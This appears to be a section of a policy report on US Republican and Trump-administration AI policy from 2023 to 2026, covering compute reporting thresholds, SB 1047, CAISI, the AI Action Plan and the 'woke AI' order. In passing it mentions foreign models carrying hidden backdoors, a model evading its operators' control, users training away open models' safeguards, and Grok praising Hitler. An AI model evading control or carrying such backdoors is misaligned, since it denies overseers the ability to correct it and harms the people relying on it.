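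The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb estimates this total by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, and then by six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38 percent of the threshold, which matches the figure from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing use. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold with a model of that size. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 5.0 × 10^25, half the threshold, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

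The first model that Epoch AI estimates crossed the order's reporting threshold was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. The Commerce Department acknowledged that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" and was aiming at the next generation. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a rule the department proposed in the Federal Register in September 2024, would have required companies to report every quarter any training run above the threshold that they planned for the next six months, and then to answer detailed questions within 30 days. The department had sent likely developers a compulsory survey in January 2024, but it never finalized the rule.

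Biden also set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners also had to report computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, then the standard hardware for training. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days, though real training runs use only part of a cluster's theoretical speed.

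Computing power is a convenient trigger because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. But it is a less reliable guide to what the model will be able to do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. Biden had told the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly, but officials would have had to notice such a change and act on it.

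Two days after Biden signed the order, his administration announced an AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the government's standards agency, to write the testing guidance. The institute had no power to regulate. Its staff developed tests and relied on companies for access, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let them examine major new models before and after release. Biden had not mentioned the institute in the order, so repealing the order would not by itself close it.

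The order's provisions on civil rights and bias are longer than those on frontier models. Biden wrote that AI policy must be consistent with "advancing equity and civil rights" and told the attorney general to report on AI in sentencing, parole and predictive policing. The Labor Department had to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in automated hiring, and the housing department had to publish guidance on discrimination in tenant screening. Health officials were to plan how states should use algorithms in public benefits, including ways for people to appeal to a human.

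### Testing the Republican objections

Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to help presidents secure supplies for the military. The Act lets a president demand information, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The Commerce Department reasoned that because arms manufacturers were building AI into their products, the government needed to know which models companies were developing, how reliable they were and whether an enemy could tamper with them. In a legal brief, the Mercatus Center called the order's use of the Act a "significant overreach." It argued that the Act defines national defense narrowly and that earlier presidents had used it for tangible supply-chain and production crises.

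The Act gives the government broad power to collect information, and the Commerce Department had long used it for compulsory surveys of industries. That makes the January 2024 survey fairly easy to defend. The objection is stronger against permanent quarterly reporting on safety tests, which looks more like supervising an industry than studying its capacity. No court ruled on the question before the order ended. Biden's decision to act without Congress, which Thierer had criticized, also made the policy easy to cancel. Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order at the White House, told TIME that the dispute showed why Congress needed to legislate.

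Free-market Republicans and much of the industry complained that the order would hurt innovation. Cruz described a draft as creating "barriers to innovation disguised as safety measures." Carl Szabo of NetChoice, the trade association that had fought the Florida and Texas social media laws, told TIME that the order imposed "complex burdens on small businesses and innovators." This is wrong about the reporting duty. The Commerce Department expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them well-resourced, and estimated their total work at 5,000 hours a year, or about two and a half full-time employees. The department had an interest in a low estimate, but even ten times as much work would be small for companies that spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model.

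Critics had better grounds for worrying about what might come later. Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, complained in December 2023 of efforts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D" (FLOPs are the operations that the threshold counts). Once a threshold and a reporting office exist, a later administration can lower the threshold or require companies to get permission rather than just report. A fixed threshold also covers more companies over time as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. But a statute could deal with this by limiting what officials may ask for and requiring a new vote before they could ask for more.

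J.D. Vance, then a senator from Ohio, made the argument about regulatory capture at a Senate commerce committee hearing in July 2024, days before Trump chose him as his running mate. He said that chief executives of leading AI companies often came to Congress to describe terrible dangers and ask for quick regulation, and he worried that the resulting rules would serve those companies rather than consumers. Vance had been a venture capitalist, but Askonas told Lee that Vance was also probably the Republican senator friendliest to Lina Khan, Biden's antitrust chief at the Federal Trade Commission. His suspicion of large companies therefore drew on both investors' and populists' complaints.

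Vance's warning about regulatory capture applies better to the licensing bills that some of his Republican colleagues supported than to anything Biden had done. Vance did have some evidence. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models, and an established firm can afford a license when a newcomer may not. But Biden's order required no license, and its reporting duty applied only to the biggest developers. NetChoice, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, also wanted the order repealed, which is hard to reconcile with a simple story of capture.

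The charge of political bias was the most popular with Republican audiences. In February 2024, Google's Gemini gave them an example when it produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Vance wrote the next month that one of the biggest AI risks was partisans using it to spread left-wing bias, and that the solution was open source, meaning models whose weights anyone can download and modify. But Google had designed Gemini's behavior itself, and nothing in Biden's order required it. The order's civil rights sections mostly concern decisions about jobs, housing, benefits and prison sentences, where discrimination was already illegal.

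In his AI order, Biden encouraged financial regulators to have lenders check their models for "bias or disparities affecting protected groups." Many conservatives reject the idea that unequal outcomes between groups are evidence of discrimination, and they expect companies under such a rule to adjust their models until the outcomes are equal. Supporters of the checks reply that a model trained on past decisions can reproduce old discrimination without anyone intending it, and that nobody will notice unless someone compares the outcomes.

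Republicans also objected that the administration had defined "safety" too broadly. Ball, Lee's co-host and then a research fellow at Mercatus, said that Biden's officials had made AI safety a very broad concept that included anti-discrimination. The order partly supports this, since it defines red-teaming as a search for flaws including "harmful or discriminatory outputs," unforeseen behavior and misuse. But it put the frontier-model reports and the civil rights measures in separate sections, so a Republican president could have kept one and dropped the other. Fields-Meyer told TIME that it would be "concerning to every American" if Trump's campaign considered the national security safeguards radical liberal ideas.

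### Trump's campaign and the platform

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel Biden's order. He also said he would outlaw AI censorship of Americans (Defense One, 2024). He had extended the dispute over social media moderation to AI, and neither pledge addressed dangerous capabilities. Many of his listeners would have understood AI first as a tool that Facebook or Google could use against them.

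Trump sounded more worried in interviews. In February 2024 he told Fox Business that AI might be the most dangerous thing of all because nobody had a real solution to it, and that something had to be done quickly. He was talking mainly about deepfakes, and described a fake video of himself endorsing a product. In June he told the podcaster Logan Paul that AI was a superpower and that the country should lead in it, though he also found it alarming. Trump's remarks show that he did not share the investors' confidence that AI was harmless, but he proposed no measure to go with them and did not say that he supported testing frontier models.

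The platform committee approved the new Republican platform on July 8, 2024, and the convention adopted it a week later. The platform was 16 pages long, compared with 66 in 2016, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New GOP platform reflects Trump’s dramatic reshaping of the party*. It covers AI in two sentences under the heading "Champion Innovation," between cryptocurrency and space. The Republican Party (2024) promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order," which it said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas." In the order's place, it supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing."

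In the first sentence of the platform's AI plank, the delegates promised to repeal Biden's order, which a president could do in a day. They condemned the whole order without distinguishing the reports on biological weapons from the guidance on tenant screening. The second sentence names two values but no agency or law, and "in its place" does not commit anyone to writing a replacement. The delegates did not mention catastrophic risk, competition with China in AI, or the power of states to regulate. In July, allies of Trump were also drafting an order under which industry-led bodies would evaluate models and protect them from foreign adversaries. Some people around him therefore wanted some form of testing, but the platform included none of these proposals.

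Elsewhere in the document, Republicans gave "free speech" some content by promising to stop the federal government from "colluding with anyone to censor Lawful Speech," but they used "human flourishing" only once and did not define it. In moral philosophy and Catholic teaching, the phrase usually means a life in which people develop their abilities and live well with others. A religious conservative could take it as a promise to protect families and human dignity from machines, while a technology investor could take it to mean cheaper medicine and faster growth. These readings lead to opposite policies on issues such as chatbots for children.

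Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told TIME that the phrase "human flourishing" was a subtle but pernicious departure from frameworks such as human rights and civil liberties. Her point is fair insofar as people can sue over a violated right but not over a lack of flourishing. But a party platform is not legally binding, and existing civil rights laws would apply with or without Biden's order. The phrase's vagueness was more useful inside the party, where it let groups that disagreed about AI support the same sentence.

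Republican voters may have been more cautious about AI than the platform. In a late June 2024 poll that TIME reported, 75 percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats preferred "a careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to be first. The AI Policy Institute, which commissioned the poll, favors stricter AI rules, and many people will choose a careful option over one that sounds reckless. AI was not a major issue in the election.

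### Republican proposals in Congress

While Trump campaigned against Biden's order, several Republican senators were working on laws that would have gone further. In September 2023 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, published a one-page framework for AI legislation. They wanted an independent body to license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models or used AI in high-risk settings such as facial recognition. The body could audit the companies, and people harmed by AI could sue them. They also wanted Congress to state that Section 230 does not protect AI companies from these lawsuits.

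In December 2023 Hawley tried to pass a bill on that last point by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Cruz blocked it. Both men had been attacking the same technology companies in 2020, but they disagreed about AI. Hawley thought Congress had left social media alone for too long and should not repeat the mistake. Cruz thought the United States had come to lead the internet industry because the Clinton administration had regulated it lightly, and that AI needed the same treatment.

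John Thune of South Dakota, whom Republicans elected as their Senate leader in November 2024, took a position between them. In November 2023 he and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that sorted AI systems by how companies used them. Companies deploying "high-impact" systems, which affect decisions on matters such as housing, jobs or credit, would report to the Commerce Department on how they managed risks. Companies deploying "critical-impact" systems, such as those running important infrastructure, would have to certify that they met the department's standards. Free-market Republicans could accept self-certification more easily than a licensing requirement. However, sorting systems by use can miss a general-purpose model whose dangerous abilities are discovered only after its release.

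Mitt Romney of Utah was the Republican most concerned with catastrophic risk. In April 2024 he published a framework with Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King. It covered only biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks, and only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden had used. Companies would have to notify the government before training such a model and get a license before releasing it. Sellers of large amounts of computing power would have to know who their customers were. The four senators had not yet decided whether a new agency or an existing department should be in charge.

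Romney and Moran wanted Congress to give the government more power over frontier models than Biden had claimed, without any of the provisions on bias that other Republicans opposed. Their framework shows that a Republican could accept most of the objections to Executive Order 14110 and still want stricter rules for the most capable models, but it attracted few other Republicans. Romney and his colleagues turned it into a bill in December 2024, two weeks before he retired, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

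The AI Safety Institute had Republican supporters too. Senators Todd Young of Indiana and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee joined two Democrats on a bill to establish it in law. The Senate commerce committee approved that bill and Thune's on July 31, 2024, but the full Senate voted on neither. Few Republicans outside the committees had to take a position, so it is hard to know how much support a separate safety bill would have had.

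In the House, the leaders of both parties appointed a task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats in February 2024. Its chairman was Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has a master's degree in AI and founded a video game company. The task force published its report, with 89 recommendations, in December 2024. The members wanted Congress to proceed in steps and to rely mainly on existing regulators, so that officials who already oversee medical devices would also oversee the AI in them. They supported further work at NIST on standards and evaluation but did not propose licenses for frontier models. All twelve Democrats signed the report, which was closer to Vought's 2020 memo than to Hawley's or Romney's proposals.

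### The investors who moved to Trump

Trump told Logan Paul that "tech guys" in California had given him $12 million and had "never been into doing that," according to TIME. The investor David Sacks had just held a fundraiser for him in San Francisco. Musk endorsed Trump on July 13, 2024, after a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania, and later spent more than $250 million on the election. On July 16, Horowitz and his partner Marc Andreessen said they would support Trump too. Andreessen had backed Democrats for much of his career.

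These men belong to what people began to call the tech right. In the conversation with Lee, Ball summarized the bargain they believed Democrats had broken: technology investors would help fund the party and accept its social and economic policies, and in return it would leave their businesses alone. Askonas had attributed the break partly to investors' move into more heavily regulated industries. He added that Republicans already give entrepreneurs "a natural place of honor," which appealed to people used to criticism from the left. Most of these new supporters came from venture capital and start-ups, while employees of the largest technology companies still donated overwhelmingly to Democrats.

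AI was one of several reasons Andreessen and Horowitz supported Trump. They also objected to Biden's proposal to tax some very rich people's unrealized capital gains, meaning gains on investments they had not yet sold, and to his regulators' treatment of cryptocurrency. In their platform, just before the paragraph on AI, Republicans promised to end the "unAmerican Crypto crackdown."

The investors' strongest grievance about AI came from a meeting in May 2024. Askonas told Lee that, according to Andreessen, Biden officials had told him not to bother investing in open-source AI because the government would let only a few companies build advanced systems and would work closely with them. Askonas said this helped lead Andreessen and Horowitz to endorse Trump. If officials did say this, they were planning the regulatory capture that Vance had warned about, which an investor in start-ups had good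 reason to oppose.

Andreessen's account comes from one side of a private conversation, and he gave it after the election. The administration's public record is evidence against it. Biden's order required the Commerce Department to study models with openly available weights, and in July 2024 the department recommended monitoring them for risks but not restricting them. Askonas nonetheless believed that the country had come close to centralized control of AI. He thought Biden's order began this by concentrating AI policy in the White House and spreading through the agencies a version of AI safety that covered misinformation. He also credited the order with some good, such as creating a framework for agencies to adopt AI.

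The tech right disagreed about regulation, as a dispute in California showed that summer. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, had written SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms," such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The state's attorney general could sue developers that did not comply.

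Andreessen's firm campaigned against SB 1047. The cost threshold exempted almost every start-up, but many start-ups build their products on open models from larger companies. If Meta feared liability for what others did with Llama, it might stop releasing new versions, and the start-ups would lose a free alternative to OpenAI and Google. Wiener answered that developers only had to take reasonable care and were not liable for every misuse. Opponents doubted that anyone could know what reasonable care meant for a model that other people can alter after its release.

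Musk called it a tough decision but said in August that California should probably pass the bill. He had warned about AI for a decade and thought governments should regulate it like any other technology that could endanger the public. Askonas also offered Lee a less flattering explanation, that Musk was hampering competitors in California while he built xAI in Texas. But Wiener's bill would have covered companies that did business in California wherever they trained their models, and xAI was then starting up a cluster of about 100,000 H100 chips in Memphis, enough to put it over the bill's threshold. Musk was therefore supporting a rule that would soon have applied to his own company, though he may still have expected it to burden his rivals more.

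California's legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29, arguing that it regulated models by their size and cost even though smaller ones used in sensitive settings could be just as dangerous. By then Musk and Andreessen were both supporting Trump, whose platform could be read as favoring either man's position.

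## The new administration's AI policy, January to July 2025

When Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025, the Republican platform committed him to repealing Biden's AI order but included little about what should replace it. His officials developed a replacement policy over the next six months. They immediately ended the reporting requirement for frontier models, but kept the office that tested models for national security risks and most of Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI. They also added a rule on political bias in the models that agencies buy.

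### The people in charge

Trump created the post of special adviser for AI and crypto for David Sacks, who had hosted the San Francisco fundraiser in June 2024. Sacks, a former PayPal executive, ran the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. He could stay at the firm because he worked for the government part-time, and the firm moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI, according to *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025).

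Sriram Krishnan became senior White House policy adviser on AI. He had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned against California's SB 1047. His appointment set off the first public fight between the tech right and the populist right, weeks before the inauguration. Activists including Laura Loomer objected to his support for admitting more skilled immigrants. Musk and Sacks defended him, and Trump took their side.

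Michael Kratsios, who had helped run AI policy in the first term, returned to direct the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In between, he worked at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. The Senate confirmed him by 74 votes to 25, with at least 21 members of the Democratic caucus voting for him.

Vance had ties to both camps. Peter Thiel had employed him as an investor and put $15 million behind his 2022 Senate campaign, and Vance's chief of staff, Jacob Reses, had worked for Hawley. Free-market Republicans had allies in Vought at the budget office and, from April, Dean Ball, who left the Mercatus Center for Kratsios's staff and became the main drafter of the AI Action Plan. Security hawks had influence through the national security adviser, who was Michael Waltz until May and then Marco Rubio. Nobody in this group came from AI safety research. Musk had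 warned about AI for longer than any of them, but he spent his four months in government cutting agencies' staff and budgets.

### Revoking Biden's order

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of taking office, along with many of Biden's other orders. By then agencies had finished most of the studies and guidelines that Biden had asked for. The major provision still in effect required developers to share details of their most powerful models with the government, as O'Brien and Parvini (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*.

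That reporting duty had barely taken effect, because the Commerce Department had never finalized its rule and, by Epoch AI's estimates, no released model had yet crossed the threshold. Ending it therefore spared companies very little work, but the government lost its only general authority to see safety test results just as the models it covered were about to appear.

Revoking Biden's order did not undo what agencies had already done under it, so on January 23 Trump issued Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He told Sacks, Kratsios's office and the national security adviser to review all of those actions, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. That policy, stated in one sentence, was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of national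 security, a competitive economy and "human flourishing," the phrase from the party's platform. Trump gave the budget office 60 days to revise Biden's memos on federal AI and his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

He did not name any policy that was holding back companies. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office under Biden, told O'Brien and Parvini that the order seemed "backward looking" because it had agencies review programs that were already helping people. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that supports AI safeguards, called it a placeholder until the administration had a strategy. Gastfriend's description fits the text better, since apart from the review, the order consists mainly of deadlines. The administration issued its substantive policies in April and July.

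### Vance in Paris

On February 11 Vance addressed the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in a series of intergovernmental meetings that Britain started in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit. He told the other leaders that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity," not AI safety. He made four points, which Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) gives in full. He said that American AI would remain the world's standard and other countries' first choice of partner, that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, that American AI would stay free of ideological bias and would not become a tool of censorship, and that the administration would keep AI's growth "pro-worker."

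Vance repeated his Senate argument about regulatory capture and complained that the EU's data protection law imposes high legal costs on small firms, leading some to block European users altogether. He also said that protecting a child from a predator online is different from keeping an adult from an opinion that the government considers misinformation, and he thought European officials had confused the two. He warned that the United States would resist governments considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

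Vance's most quoted line was that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." Near the end of the speech, he added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window," only that "focus matters." He didn't say which safety concerns he would keep, but he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and to stop hostile governments from acquiring AI that could threaten Americans.

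The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank where Thierer now worked, praised the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a vision based on permissionless innovation. That description fits the parts on Europe, but Vance also warned against letting "massive players" dominate AI and use it to control what people think, and he guaranteed workers a seat at the table in all major policy decisions. Neither idea comes from Thierer. Vance also predicted flatly that AI "will never replace human beings," offering little evidence beyond saying that most immediate uses supplement people's work.

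Vance's speech changed no law. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing statement, which called for AI that was ethical, safe and trustworthy, and Fox News reported that their reasons were not immediately clear. Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Britain, like the United States, was dropping the word "safety," but British officials had probably planned the new name before Vance spoke, so it is weak evidence of his influence.

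### The government's own AI

Vought issued the two budget office memos on April 3, ten days late. The first, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), directed agencies to adopt AI faster and remove bureaucratic requirements that stood in the way. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "outdated procurement processes" for slow adoption in a White House (2025) announcement.

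The safeguards for agencies' use of AI changed less than the tone of the policy. Biden's budget office had set rules for AI systems that affect people's rights and for those that affect their safety, and Vought combined the two categories into one called "high-impact" AI. Agencies must still test such a system before they use it, assess its effects in writing, monitor it and let a human step in. People affected by its decisions must have some remedy or appeal, as the law firm Hunton explains in *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. An agency must stop using a system if it cannot control the risks.

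Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) describes the continuity with Biden's memos as "more striking than the change." Vought kept the position of chief AI officer that Biden had created in each agency. Agencies can still waive a safeguard if they report the waiver publicly and justify it. But Vought dropped election infrastructure and the copying of a person's likeness without consent from the list of high-impact uses, and moved the compliance deadline from December 2024 to April 2026. In January, Nelson had said that 60 days would show whose rights the administration thought deserved protection. Vought's memos mostly protect the same people as before, at least on paper.

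Under the second memo, which covered purchasing, suppliers may not train commercial models on nonpublic government data without the agency's explicit consent, and agencies should buy American AI where they can. Brookings pointed out that a budget office memo binds agencies, not contractors, so these terms bind suppliers only once agencies write them into contracts.

Vought exempted national security systems, as Biden had, and left private companies' products out of the first memo. For regulating those products, he referred agencies to the guidance he had signed in November 2020, which warned against a precautionary approach.

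### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The AI Safety Institute survived the repeal of Biden's order. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February, and its future was uncertain for some months. On June 3 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that national security had long served as a pretext for "censorship and regulations."

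The complaint is odd because the institute had no power to regulate or censor anyone. According to the list of tasks below Lutnick's remark, CAISI would make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified tests of abilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The old institute had done the same work on much the same terms. Lutnick added assignments to examine foreign models for hidden backdoors and political influence and to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation of American technology abroad, but he did not mention loss of human control.

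Supporters of AI safety disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the new center as continuing the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from reducing long-term risks toward "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all."

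MacKenzie's view fits the tasks better, since a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons works the same way under either name. Carvao's view fits the priorities better. The phrase "demonstrable risks" resembles Thierer's condition that a harm be tangible and probable before the government acts, and it gives officials a reason to leave out dangers that nobody can yet demonstrate. But if a model evaded its operators' control in a laboratory, that risk would become demonstrable, and CAISI could study it under its existing instructions.

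### The AI Action Plan

Trump released the AI Action Plan on July 23, a day late, at a Washington event hosted in part by *All-In*, a podcast Sacks co-hosted. The 28-page plan lists more than 90 actions under three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, includes the full text as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan is a set of instructions and suggestions to agencies. It provides no money and places no duty on private companies, although some of the actions would lead to rules if agencies carried them out.

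Most of the deregulation is in the first pillar. The budget office was to work with every agency to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. The Federal Trade Commission's investigations under Biden and its past settlements were to be reviewed for theories of liability that burden AI companies. NIST was to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Three weeks after the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws, the administration also proposed to steer federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" ones. States would remain free to pass "prudent" laws, but the administration did not define either term.

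In the second pillar, the administration argued that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China expanded its grid, and that permits made it nearly impossible to build quickly. A federal agency normally has to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. The plan called for categorical exclusions, which exempt classes of projects from detailed study, for data center work that does not usually do significant harm. It also asked agencies to find federal land for data centers and their power plants, and to keep existing power stations from closing too early. The same day, Trump signed an order on data center permits that revoked a Biden order of January 2025, which had also offered federal land to data centers but with more conditions.

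The parts of the plan most relevant to catastrophic risk are spread across the first and third pillars. There the plan warns that the most capable models could soon create "novel national security risks" through cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a premise Vance had left out in Paris. CAISI would test frontier models for these dangers, and agencies would recruit leading AI researchers to help. The plan argues that because American models are the most advanced, their risks are a preview of what adversaries will have soon afterward. That gives security hawks a reason to test American companies' models even if they have no interest in regulating those companies.

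The plan goes further than Biden did on biological weapons. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders by checking both the sequence and the customer before shipping. Biden had tied federal research money to the use of suppliers that screen, but relied on suppliers to attest that they did so. The plan calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation," and for suppliers to share data so that a customer refused by one cannot go to another. Trump had already ordered a revised screening policy in May 2025, with a 90-day deadline, but none had been issued by the end of August.

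The plan also says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood." It proposes a program under the Defense Department's research agency on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), control of AI systems, and robustness against attack. The stated reason is that commanders cannot rely on a system in battle if nobody can predict what it will do. Researchers who fear losing control of AI want much the same studies, so grants from the program would be useful to them too.

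The Action Plan has no means of making a company cooperate. CAISI would test models "in partnership with" their developers, so a developer could decline, or withhold the model that most needed testing. Biden's order required companies to report their test results, and Romney's bill would have gone much further by letting the government refuse a license. The subjects the Action Plan covers are closer to what AI safety advocates had asked for than Vance's speech suggested, but the plan is much weaker than Biden's policy because it makes government scrutiny voluntary.

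The plan also offered something to two other groups in the party. The populist right got a "worker-first" agenda, with a research office at the Labor Department to study AI's effect on jobs and money to quickly retrain people who lose theirs to AI. That agenda is in tension with Vance's assurance in February that AI would never replace anyone. Security hawks got proposals to check the location of advanced chips after their sale and to control more of the parts used in making them, though the administration had decided in the same month as the plan to let Nvidia resume some chip sales to China.

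### The order against "woke AI"

On the day he released the plan, Trump also signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It responded to a complaint Republicans had made since 2024, when Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures. The order cites that example without naming Google, along with a model that would not approve of "misgendering" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. All its examples concern left-wing bias. It does not mention that Musk's chatbot Grok had praised Hitler in public posts two weeks earlier.

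Agencies may buy a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, only if it follows two principles. Under the first, "truth-seeking," a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Under the second, "ideological neutrality," developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's only named example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which it describes as including concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

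A supplier can satisfy the neutrality principle largely by showing the agency the model's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user's question), specifications or test results, and should not normally have to hand over the weights. If a model breaks the contract and the supplier does not fix it in a reasonable time, the agency can cancel and charge the supplier for removing the model. The budget office can make exceptions for national security systems.

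The details came on December 11, three weeks late, when Vought (2025) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Suppliers must provide documents describing how they trained a model, how they reduce its risks and how it scored on tests of accuracy and bias, and a way for users to report bad answers, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their policies, and the guidance expires after two years. The Department of Energy (2026) was still circulating a letter about it in May.

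Critics objected that a rule about a model's viewpoint regulates speech. In 2024 the Supreme Court indicated that choosing what to include in a social media feed can be protected expression, and a developer makes a similar choice when deciding how a model should discuss race. An official who can cancel a contract over "ideological dogmas" has influence over that choice. The term is also vague enough to make companies cautious, and Brookings asked what it would mean in practice. The rule may also affect the models that private customers use because, as Brookings had noted of the April memos, suppliers rarely keep separate standards for public and private customers.

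The administration's reply is in the order itself, where Trump wrote that officials should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" sold privately, but that the government must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. A company that dislikes the terms can still sell to other customers. The order also directs the budget office to let suppliers comply in different ways.

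The government may generally decide what it wants to buy, including what a product should say on its behalf. But in a 2013 case about AIDS funding, the Supreme Court held that the government may not use money to make recipients adopt its opinions outside the funded program. A contract clause would therefore be fairly easy to defend if it covered only the version of a product that federal employees use, and much harder if it covered the public version. Trump did not make this distinction when he encouraged "all American companies" to join him in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology," according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

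The rule may be too weak to do what either side expected. Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticized Vought's guidance for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for doing little about existing contracts. Companies that judge their own neutrality have less to fear from the government, which also learns less from their evaluations.

### The argument for dominance

In the statement that opens *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), Trump called it a national security imperative for the United States to hold "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." The reasoning is that AI will determine much of the balance of military and economic power, so falling behind China would be worse than most of what could go wrong at home. On the day Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model nearly as good as OpenAI's best, and many in Washington concluded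 that the American lead was only months long. If they are right, a rule that slows American developers harms national security even when it would otherwise be sensible. The administration also wanted to export whole packages of chips, models and software, because it expected countries that could not buy American AI to buy Chinese AI and come to depend on it.

The administration supported open models because start-ups can adapt them without depending on a larger company, and hospitals or agencies can run them without sending sensitive data outside. Researchers also need access to a model's weights for many experiments. The administration thought that open models could become global standards, and preferred that those be American. The plan does not discuss the counterargument that nobody can recall a model's weights after release and that users can train away its safeguards. Biden's Commerce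 Department had weighed those dangers in 2024 and also recommended against restrictions, so the two administrations differed more in their enthusiasm for open models than in their rules.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Sacks called pessimism about AI a "self-inflicted injury" and worried that the United States could lose the AI race if it had "1,200 different AI laws in the states." He cited a survey in which 83 percent of people in China but only 39 percent of Americans thought AI was more beneficial than harmful (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). State legislators had introduced roughly 1,200 AI bills in 2025 but passed only a small fraction of them.

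The reporting requirement that Trump removed is a poor example of regulation holding the United States back in the AI race, because it burdened companies so little. Electricity, chips and building permits limit American developers far more. The second pillar of the plan addresses those limits, so it is much more closely tied to American dominance in AI than the repeal of Biden's order is.

Sacks made his fullest case against fears of AI in an August 2025 post on X, which Lichtenberg summarized. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," Sacks wrote, referring mainly to the prediction of a rapid takeoff, in which one model starts to improve itself and leaves every competitor behind. He argued that five American companies were instead competing at the frontier, and that the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. He added that open models offered 80 to 90 percent of the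 capability for 10 to 20 percent of the cost, which also kept any one company from controlling the technology. He expected start-ups to build specialized products on top of general models, which would spread profits and power widely.

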